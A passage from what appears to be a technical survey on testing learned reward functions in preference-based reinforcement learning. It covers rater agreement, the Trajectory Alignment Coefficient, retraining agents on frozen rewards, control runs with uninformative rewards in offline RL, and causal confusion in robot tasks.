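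The best possible score depends on how much the raters disagree. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to compare recordings of races, with at least two people judging each pair. The raters agreed 78.5 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for an automatic judge, but a judge that always picks the majority's choice can score higher. If all pairs are equally contentious, 78.5 per cent agreement means that about 88 per cent of people side with the majority, so this judge would match a rater's choice about 88 per cent of the time. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the limit is 78.5 per cent. A held-out accuracy of 80 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible score or well below it.

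### Watching a trained agent

A more common check is to train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if the behaviour looks wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. This check can mislead because the behaviour depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

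Booth and colleagues measured the problem in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

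They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the real goal. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the training and ranking. The correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07. When they compared pairs of algorithms on 107 functions, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These low correlations partly reflect learning speed, because the measure adds up performance over the whole of training and so penalises slow learning even when the final behaviour is good. Still, how well a reward function did with one discount factor or algorithm was a poor guide to how well it would do with another.

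In a study from the same paper, 30 experts, seven of them advanced undergraduates, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better with some standard algorithm. One discarded a function that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

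In a study by Booth and colleagues, 53 per cent of the 30 experts submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. Poor training cannot explain this, because the researchers computed near-optimal policies for the submitted functions directly. The functions were valid in 83 per cent of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. An expert who watched the agent only in an easy layout might have seen nothing wrong.

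Most of the experts scored how good each situation was without considering how the scores would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for both thirsty states. Although each number looks sensible, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, because walking to the food risks thirst. Comparing whole behaviours would have exposed the mistake, since the expert would surely have ranked an agent that eats above one that only drinks. The study covers a single grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

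### Choosing revealing comparisons

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checks published reward functions for self-driving cars against how a person would rank two outcomes. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Of the nine functions described in enough detail to compute both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

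A harder test asks how much risk a reward function accepts. If p is the chance that a trip succeeds, the function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. With the returns from the earlier car example, 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, p is 50/60, or about 0.83. This reward function therefore prefers driving as long as more than five trips in six succeed. The nine published functions did badly on this test too. None required driving as safe as the estimated record of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious would accept 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver has. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

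*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* argues that designers can start with a small crash penalty and raise it as the agent improves, while the true reward keeps the right tolerance for risk throughout. This answers a common defence of small penalties, which is that a heavy one teaches an unskilled agent never to move.

The paper also suggests a way to find pairs worth comparing. If a trained car drives in circles to collect a reward for progress, the designer can record the drive, edit a copy just enough to remove the circling, and compute both returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function has a loophole.

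### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Tests like these find particular errors. Muslimani and colleagues combine many comparisons into one score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours, each of which is either a trajectory (a full record of states and actions) or a gamble between trajectories. The reward function orders the same pairs by expected return. The score is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

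score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In the car example, the reward function ranks the risky driving style, which has an average return of 4, above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the person had ranked risky driving and staying parked equally, the score would have been 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91.

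Without ties, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it measures the same thing as held-out accuracy on a different scale. It improves on held-out accuracy by having people compare whole behaviours chosen for variety, whereas held-out accuracy typically uses short segments from the agent's own training. The score also weights every pair equally, regardless of the stakes, so a reward function can get a fairly high score, such as 0.67, even if it would lead to deploying a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

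Potential shaping leaves the score unchanged if trajectories never end and both behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, because it then shifts both returns equally. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the starting distributions must match for this to hold. In the two-state world, an agent that starts at A and stays there has a return of 30, while one that starts at B, moves to A and stays there has a return of 27. A potential of 5 at A and 0 at B changes these returns to 25 and 27, which reverses their order without changing any optimal policy. If a recording stops early, the return also includes the potential of the last state, so shaping that preserves the optimal policies can change the score even when the starting states match.

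The score can also compare two reward functions. Kharyal and colleagues use it to compare learned rewards with the benchmark reward. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, five methods scored between −0.01 and 0.63. This comparison again has the problem that the benchmark is only a stand-in for a person.

### Does the score help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty world. The participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert", with video clips, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions under each of three conditions. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen function outperformed agents trained on the other, both at the end of training and over the course of it, averaged over three algorithms and many settings.

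| What participants saw | Share of successful choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| The functions and their scores | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| The functions, their scores and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Without the score, 55 per cent of participants did no better than chance. But the "expert" was the task's own metric, the number of steps without hunger, which also determined which choices counted as successes, so the ranking was correct by construction. The study shows that practitioners can make good use of a reliable score, but it does not show how reliable a score based on a real expert's ranking would be.

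*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used human judgements and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated craft has to land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of clips, and 11 practitioners each saw 15 of the pairs and tuned the eight weights to match the researcher's judgements. All 11 could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the score.

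Agents trained on rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other group (p = 0.042). The group with the score also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. But the groups were tiny, and the one with the 20 per cent landing rate had only five people. Its reported standard error is what one would expect if one person's reward had always worked and the other four people's rewards never had. In that case, one more reward that always worked would have doubled the group's landing rate.

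### From a score to a training loss

Even with the score, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times, so Muslimani and colleagues also built a version that a computer can optimise directly. The score jumps whenever a pair changes order and is flat everywhere else, which gives ordinary training methods no direction to follow. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

loss = 1 − average of [ y × tanh(α × (G(A) − G(B))) ]

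Here y is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if they preferred B. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how much weight it gives a badly wrong prediction. Suppose the person prefers B but the reward function gives A a return that is 2 higher. The cross-entropy loss is 2.13, and it rises to 10 if the gap grows to 10. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss rises only from 1.96 to 2.00. A label that the reward function cannot fit, perhaps because the rater clicked carelessly, therefore still strongly influences training under cross-entropy but has almost no influence under Soft-TAC.

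In the limit of a very steep curve, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that order every training pair correctly, provided that at least one candidate can do so. This still holds with some wrong labels, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. However, these functions all have the same loss, even though they may rank other behaviours quite differently. The steep curve also discards information about the size of gaps in reward, which the Bradley-Terry model is used to estimate from how often raters are inconsistent.

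With human labels, reward functions trained with the Soft-TAC loss had modest gains over those trained with cross-entropy. On Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time with the Soft-TAC reward, 50 per cent with the cross-entropy reward and 100 per cent with the default reward. The difference between the two losses was not statistically significant on Lunar Lander, Reacher or Hopper.

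Soft-TAC's clearest gain over cross-entropy came in Gran Turismo 7, where the only weight to learn was for progress along the track. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and an average best lap of 278 seconds, while Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 and an average best lap of 271 seconds. But a program labelled these pairs by lap time, so the result is evidence about the loss and provides little evidence about recovering what a person wants.

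### How many comparisons the score needs

In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores computed from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores from 1,200. This is encouraging because a person can rank 12 trajectories, which gives 66 pairs. But the result only shows that the score is stable in a simple environment.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the score predicts which agents a judge will prefer after training. A language model wrote ten candidate reward functions per round for Gran Turismo 7, and the researchers trained agents only on the five with the highest scores. A vision-language model then compared the trained agents. The researchers later computed scores from random subsets of all 400 of its comparisons and checked whether the reward function with the higher score had produced the preferred agent. The scores predicted this clearly better than chance only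 when they were computed from about 100 comparisons. The original runs had collected at most 40 each, so selecting reward functions by score had probably helped little. The test may also overstate the scores' accuracy, because the subsets came from the same 400 comparisons used to check them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, still prefer the score to the performance of a trained agent. Training an agent takes a lot of computation on their tasks, which include setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and dosing insulin. They also argue that an agent's performance reflects only the behaviours the reward function ranks highest, while the score covers the whole ranking, provided the set of trajectories is large and diverse.

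That condition is hard to meet, and the top of the ranking matters most for an agent that maximises reward. Suppose a reward function ranks 500 behaviours correctly but puts a disastrous 501st, which should be last, in first place. It gets 500 of the 125,250 pairs wrong and scores 0.99, but an agent that maximises it will choose the disastrous behaviour. If the set leaves out that behaviour, the reward function scores 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 trajectories recorded while they trained agents on the true reward, which they also used in place of a person's rankings. Such recordings are unlikely to include behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage.

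### A driving test for agents

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the test with the fewest questions that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones, while limiting how often aligned agents fail and misaligned agents pass. They call a policy aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the person's reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible.

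The guarantees need two strong assumptions. One is that the agent acts optimally for some reward function of its own. The other is that this function is a weighted sum of features that the person's reward also uses. A question about two trajectories then checks a single inequality,

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where w is the agent's list of weights and Φ(A) adds up the discounted features along trajectory A. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half. With enough of them, every set of weights that remains leads to behaviour that is also optimal for the person. Many of the inequalities turn out to be redundant, and dropping them shortens the test.

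In one grid world, the person's reward gives 50 for a green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to certify any agent that meets the assumptions: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. Questions about single actions give less certainty, because an agent that picks the right action once may pick a different one next time.

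If the person cannot state a reward function, the test has to be built from their answers to preference questions. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator, using a program in place of the person. One test classified every reward function correctly with only six of the 100 questions originally asked. In a pilot with labels from real people, accuracy was 72 per cent. The lower accuracy suggests that human judgement, or the mismatch between human values and the assumed features, is a bigger obstacle than the number of questions.

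The test also applies to only one environment at a time. In theory, two specially built environments are enough to verify a rational agent in every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the agent's entire policy in it.

### Narrowing the weights by asking questions

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses the same geometry to build a reward function. The designer lists measurable outcomes, such as a trip's duration and cost, and removes redundant ones. Answers to preference questions then determine the weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so with two positive weights the possibilities form a 90-degree arc. If each question cuts the remaining arc in half, ten answers narrow it to less than a tenth of a degree. With n weights, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to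 n, and extra precision requires only a few more.

The method can place the cuts this well because it constructs pairs of outcomes instead of drawing them from recordings. The person never gets a question that their earlier answers have settled, so the answers cannot conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also removes a way of catching mistakes. One careless answer can rule out the true weights, and no later answer will reveal the error, because either answer to any later question is consistent with the careless one.

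Shi and Knox report no experiments. Their method also depends on people being able to judge made-up outcomes, some of which could never happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues identify this as an open problem. Their own method uses similar questions, but so far they have used programs and language models to answer them.

### What a set of ranked behaviours leaves untested

If a reward function agrees with a person on all 100 pairs drawn independently from a large pool, we can be 95 per cent confident that it disagrees on less than about 3 per cent of that pool. This figure does not apply to behaviours from outside the pool, and training an agent produces such behaviours because it searches for the highest return. For example, Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward would pass any ranking test in which no trajectory went near the spot where it is wrong.

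Rankings of guaranteed outcomes also do not test attitudes to risk. In the car example, the ranking is the same whether the crash has a return of −50 or −200. If a person refuses the driving style that crashes one time in ten, the return for the crash must be below −90. If a person would refuse a car that crashes once in a thousand trips, it must be below −9,990, and only a comparison with odds close to one in a thousand could show that −200 is far too mild.

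Ranking whole trajectories tests only the sum of the rewards in each one. Suppose that in every ranked clip a robot arm either grasps an object and lifts it or does neither. Ignoring discounting, a reward function that gives 2 for grasping and 0 for lifting assigns each clip the same return as one that gives 1 for each, so any ranking of these clips fits both functions equally well. An agent trained on the first function could stop after the grasp and still collect the full reward.

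## Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Training a new agent can expose errors that a ranking test missed. In the retraining test, the researcher stops updating the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from random starting weights, and scores that agent on the benchmark reward. McKinney and colleagues call the new agent a relearner.

### Why the original agent is weak evidence

The original agent learned from a changing reward, and each version only had to be right about the agent's behaviour at the time. Suppose a simulated cheetah starts by flailing on its back, then shuffles, then runs. Early comparisons teach the reward network that shuffling is better than flailing, and later ones teach it which strides are better. If the network's values for flailing drift upwards in the meantime, the original agent's training doesn't reveal the error, because that agent no longer flails.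 A new agent trained on the frozen reward starts by flailing, so it receives the inflated values.

The loop also corrects errors in the reward only where the agent encounters them. When the agent finds bad behaviour that earns a high predicted reward, that behaviour appears in the next clips, the raters mark it down, and refitting lowers its predicted reward. Equally serious errors remain in behaviour the agent hasn't tried, and a new agent trained on the frozen reward may find them if it explores differently.

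McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method whose reward cannot train a second agent has not really learned a reward function. At most, it has learned a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid. That is enough for someone who only wants that agent in that environment, but it doesn't help someone who wants to train a later agent with a better algorithm or a different network.

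### The early test on Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the test on nine video games. Their original agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips per run. In most runs, a script judged the comparisons using the game score. The researchers then froze the learned reward from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

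New agents trained on the frozen reward did not do significantly better on any game than agents trained while the reward was still changing, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. As they trained, their predicted return rose while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the learned reward overvalued.

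Comparing the learned reward with the game score on the original agent's play would not have revealed the retraining failures. Ibarz and colleagues also plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of play by successfully trained agents. On Montezuma's Revenge, a reward learned from scripted labels matched the true reward reasonably well, although this was one of the games where retraining failed.

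They saw persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback, and they recommend keeping a person in the loop. This is sensible advice for training an agent, but it implies that the reward did not fully describe the task when the feedback stopped. The test took up half a page of their paper, and they did not vary the conditions to find out what makes a reward fail.

### More training for the original agent, worse rewards

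McKinney and colleagues did vary them, using HalfCheetah and a scripted rater that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula. Each reward-learning run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. The researchers changed only how long the original agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training budget, they did ten reward-learning runs and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, with the same algorithm and settings as the original agent.

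With larger budgets, the original agents earned higher benchmark returns, but the relearners earned lower ones. Judging the learned rewards by the original agents would therefore have ranked the budgets in the wrong order. With ten rewards per budget, a single unlucky fit is unlikely to have produced the trend, and having five relearners per reward helps to distinguish a bad reward from a bad training run.

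The likely explanation is the mix of segments the rater saw. In an example run of 8 million steps, most segments had a high benchmark reward, because the agent learned to run well early and kept producing good segments in later rounds. In an example run of 1 million steps, the segments were spread more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that data from the longer run lets the network overfit to differences among good runs and gives it little evidence about how to get from poor runs to good ones. The resulting reward is then a poor guide for an untrained agent.

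They offer this as a hypothesis. A direct test would hold the budget fixed and add comparisons of poor behaviour. In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent walks to a corner, however, larger budgets did not noticeably hurt the relearners, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one began to grow after 400,000 steps. The researchers suspect that an agent on such a small grid either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

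A result in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) fits this explanation. One of its baselines freezes a reward model when the agent stops acting at random, so the model's training data contains no skilled behaviour. Agents that continued training with the frozen model did as well on the true objective as the paper's oracle baseline in Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, but the same method led to reward hacking in a task called Absent Supervisor. Because the model replaced a reward signal that the agent could otherwise observe, the result provides some evidence about coverage but little about human comparisons.

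### Averaging several reward networks

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, reward errors about the outside room had misled some relearners. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents performed about the same with or without averaging, so the improvement was visible only in the relearners.

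Averaging works because a network's values are close to arbitrary where it has no data. Suppose positions inside the room have a learned value of 2, and one of the five networks gives an unvisited position outside a value of 6 while the other four give it 0. An agent that maximises that one network's reward leaves the room. The average for the position is only 1.2, so an agent that maximises the average stays inside. If the networks' errors are independent and equally large, averaging five networks reduces the typical error to about 45 per cent of a single network's.

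If the comparisons lead all five networks to the same wrong guess, averaging their outputs does not remove the error. McKinney and colleagues report the ensemble result only for the grid, and they warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

### What a relearner's failure means

A relearner can fail because the learned reward is higher for the wrong behaviour, or because the relearner did not maximise that reward. Scoring both agents with the frozen reward helps to tell these apart. If the relearner has a higher predicted return than the original agent but a lower benchmark return, the reward ranks the two agents wrongly. The Atari scores fell while predicted returns rose, which points to this kind of error. If both returns are lower for the relearner, the reward may still rank good behaviour first but be hard to learn from.

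The second case is still a defect in a reward function meant for training agents, but the remedy may be a stronger algorithm or more training. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy directly for the two-room grid, but nobody can do that for the cheetah task. The practical substitute is to train another agent on the benchmark reward with the same algorithm and number of steps, which shows how much the algorithm can achieve when the reward is right.

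### Good scores without a useful reward

The opposite mistake, crediting the learned reward with a success it did not contribute to, is easiest to make when the agent learns from recordings. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They then trained agents with advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The returns below are averages over three runs.

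| Recorded behaviour | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Ball in a medium-sized maze, random destinations | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

With zero rewards no action turns out better than any other, so the algorithm gives them all the same weight and simply imitates the recordings. If the recordings show decent running, so does the agent. The maze data show a ball rolling to one random destination after another, and imitating that is no help in reaching a particular one. (The expert cheetah row is less impressive than it looks. Even the true reward led to a return of only 468 there, far below what the same algorithm got from mediocre recordings, so the trivial rewards were matching a failure.)

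Shin and colleagues fitted rewards to scripted comparisons, chosen by five different methods, and scored the agents on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained with the true reward gets 100. On the medium cheetah data, the five methods scored between 94 and 103, but a constant reward scores 97, so these scores are no evidence that the comparisons taught the agent anything. In the medium-sized maze, the best method scored 86 and both trivial rewards scored below the random policy, so the agent's success there clearly came from the learned reward.

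For their main tests, the researchers therefore kept only the five of 17 tasks where the best uninformative alternative lost about 20 per cent or more of the achievable gain. They also built tasks that an agent could not solve just by having good data. From 1,000 recordings of random cart movements, they trained one agent to spin a pole clockwise and another to spin it counter-clockwise while keeping the cart in view. In the recordings, the pole spun in each direction for about 72 of 200 steps. The first agent spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, and the second counter-clockwise for 190. Since both agents learned from the same recordings, the difference in direction must have come from the learned rewards.

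### How a wrong reward can beat the right one

Imitation does not explain every case, because some agents trained on uninformative rewards outperform the recordings they learned from. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They tried rewards of zero, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The following scores are for one of the algorithms, ATAC, on D4RL's usual scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

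| Recorded behaviour | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies of varying skill | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Cheetah, medium and expert mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, an agent trained to minimise the true reward hops forward better than one trained to maximise it. The cause is pessimism, a precaution built into offline algorithms. An agent that learns from recordings cannot try an action to see what happens, so the algorithm gives a low value to anything the recordings do not show. As a result, the length of a recording acts as a hidden reward.

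Suppose every recorded step earns 0, the algorithm assigns −1 to every step after the agent leaves the states covered by the recordings, and the discount is 0.99. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls. If the agent copies a recording that stops after 200 steps, its expected return is −0.99²⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.99), or about −13.4. If it copies one that lasts 1,000 steps, the return is about −0.004. The agent therefore learns not to fall, even though it earns no reward for staying up. In the medium hopper data, longer recordings also have higher scores, almost in proportion, so avoiding falls is nearly the whole task. Agents trained with zero rewards stayed up for an average of 999.7 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 for agents trained on the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

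Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, among policies that stay within the recorded behaviour over the long run. If all of those policies are good, the reward hardly matters. This is the case when the recordings come from an expert, as in the walker row.

The theory also explains the failures. Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information, and on the mixed cheetah data the wrong rewards halved the score. The hopper data from many policies show several ways of staying up, some much better than others, and the agent needs a real reward to choose among them. More varied recordings make an agent depend more on its reward, which is useful for testing a reward but a drawback when the reward is poor.

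The effect of a wrong reward also depends on the algorithm. On walker data of medium and expert skill, implicit Q-learning (IQL) scored 111.0 with the true reward and 106.2 with every reward set to zero, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) fell from 109.3 to 0.8. A wrong-reward result for one algorithm therefore cannot replace a control run with another.

The experimental setup favoured the wrong rewards somewhat. The researchers chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, trying up to four settings and keeping the one with the best true score. Someone without the true reward could not do this. They also deleted the steps in which the hopper or walker falls, because otherwise falling would count as familiar behaviour. With the same deletions, the true reward scored 88.1 on the medium hopper data and the all-zero reward scored 94.0, so the deletions do not explain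 why the all-zero reward did better. On Meta-World, wrong rewards often did as well as imitation or better, but only after the researchers changed the tasks to end on success. They note that the original tasks, where every episode lasts 500 steps, generally lack this signal of success.

### How an early ending gives away the task

Episode endings also leak information about the task in ordinary online training, which uses no pessimism. Walker2D ends the episode when the robot falls, so a constant reward of +1 per step is enough to train the agent to balance, while −1 per step trains it to fall as fast as it can. If the episode instead ends when the agent reaches a goal, −1 per step becomes the useful reward because it trains the agent to get there quickly. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constant reward of +1 or −1 was often enough on standard tasks.

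Their own hopper results hint at the same effect. The constant reward led to a higher return than a reward of zero on all five hopper datasets, as expected if a positive constant favours longer episodes. On the cheetah data, where episodes don't end early, neither consistently led to a higher return. Each figure is based on only three runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A learned reward can benefit in the same way. If its values are positive on average, it teaches the robot to stay up even when its ranking of strides is worthless. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by replacing early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the game restarted. Ibarz and colleagues did the same and also blacked out the score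 on the screen so that the reward network could not read it.

Training without early endings makes the task slightly artificial, because a real robot that falls does have to stop. The alternative is to keep the early endings and measure their effect by training agents on constant positive and constant negative rewards.

### Controls for a sound test

A high score from a single relearner leaves most of these possibilities open, but the runs below rule them out if they all use the same algorithm, data and number of training steps.

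| Extra training runs | What they help to rule out |
|---|---|
| Several relearners on each of several learned rewards | One lucky or unlucky run |
| An agent trained on the benchmark reward | An algorithm too weak to solve the task with any reward |
| Agents trained on constant, random and sign-reversed rewards | Success that comes from the data or the episode endings |
| Relearners with a second algorithm, or in an altered environment | A reward that works for only one way of learning |

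The researcher should also fix the settings in advance, or choose them by a rule that ignores the benchmark score. Otherwise the benchmark reward indirectly affects the result, as it did in the survival experiments. If settings are tuned on the benchmark score only for the learned reward, the comparison is biased in its favour. Another useful control is to shuffle the learned reward's values among the recorded steps, which preserves their average and spread but removes any connection with behaviour.

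Once the control scores exist, the relevant figure is the share of the available gain that the learned reward delivers:

share = (learned − control) / (benchmark − control)

where each term is the benchmark return of an agent trained on that reward, and the control is the best of the uninformative ones. If the benchmark reward leads to a return of 100, a constant to 90 and the learned reward to 95, the usual report would be 95 per cent of benchmark performance, while the learned reward supplied half of what there was to gain. When the control nearly equals the benchmark, the fraction becomes unstable, and the task cannot test the reward at all.

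Li and colleagues propose a related number for screening datasets, the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst result among the three wrong rewards. With the best return set at 100, ATAC's scores give 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed cheetah data. A higher number means that a good score on that dataset is weaker evidence about a reward.

### Whether recent papers run them

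*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits rewards to crowdsourced comparisons and then trains policies on D4RL and Meta-World recordings. Policy training starts only after the reward is finished, so every policy is a new agent trained on a frozen reward, though it learns only from recorded behaviour. The paper compares some results with those of an agent trained on the true reward, but reports no run with zero, constant or random rewards.

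The omission affects what Yuan and colleagues can conclude. On the walker data of medium and expert skill, their method scored 108.4 and beat their true-reward baseline. They take this as a hint that learned rewards can capture something that hand-written ones miss. But they trained their policies with IQL, which scored 106.2 on the same dataset with every reward set to zero. On the corresponding hopper data, their method scored 87.6, while IQL scored 94.5 with the sign of the true reward reversed. The two studies differ in their settings and in how they treat falls, so small gaps mean little, but these results suggest that a policy can reach scores at this level without much information from raters.

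The paper's result on the hopper data from many policies is much better supported. The method scored 85.8, while IQL scored no higher than 16.5 with any of the wrong rewards. The missing controls would therefore have strengthened some of the paper's claims and weakened others. One paper cannot show how often such controls are left out, but these datasets are still used three years after two studies showed that some of them can be solved without a reward.

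*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs a different control. It freezes the learned reward and trains an agent on the sum

r = r_env + λ × r_human

where r_env is the environment's own reward, r_human is the learned one, and λ sets its weight. A good agent could owe everything to the first term. Setting λ to 0 shows how well the agent does without the learned reward, and putting shuffled values in its place shows whether any improvement depends on what the raters preferred.

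## Rewards that predict choices well and still produce the wrong behaviour

A new agent trained on a frozen reward can fail even when the reward fits the comparisons well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They supplied up to 52,326 comparisons with error-free labels, and the learned rewards predicted more than 90% of held-out choices. On two of the tasks, the agents trained on those rewards almost always failed.

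### Three robots that fail

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a particular spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the benchmark reward and recorded it while replacing between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones. A scripted rater then compared whole runs. The reward network's inputs contained everything needed to compute the benchmark reward.

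The table below shows results for the largest datasets, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give scores under the learned reward for an agent trained on it and an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return of the first agent | Learned return of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
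| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

On every task, the worse agent had the higher learned return, so the training algorithm had successfully optimised the learned reward, and the reward itself was at fault. This also held for the two smaller datasets, of 780 and 7,140 comparisons. More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 0.06 to 0.60, but hardly at all in Itch Scratching.

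The data are less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs from just 324 runs, and the test set is all the pairs from 60 other runs made in the same way. If those 60 runs were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about 85 per cent of the test pairs would compare a more random run with a less random one. Many of these pairs are probably easy. High accuracy on them shows that a reward can tell competent behaviour from clumsy behaviour, which is much less than recovering the task.

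### The spoon behind the head

In every successful recorded run, the feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth from in front of the face. The learned reward came to depend on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have depended on the distance between them.

Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The intended reward is −|x| and the learned one is −x. Both are −20 when the spoon is 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, and both are 0 at the lips. Ten centimetres past the lips, the intended reward is −10 but the learned reward is +10. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore keeps moving the spoon past the lips, and the simulated robot did push it into the patient's head and even behind it.

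These two functions agree on every comparison made in front of the face, so collecting more of those comparisons cannot separate them. Tien and colleagues call this kind of error causal confusion, meaning that the learned reward depends on something that accompanied the preferred behaviour in the data rather than on what made it preferable.

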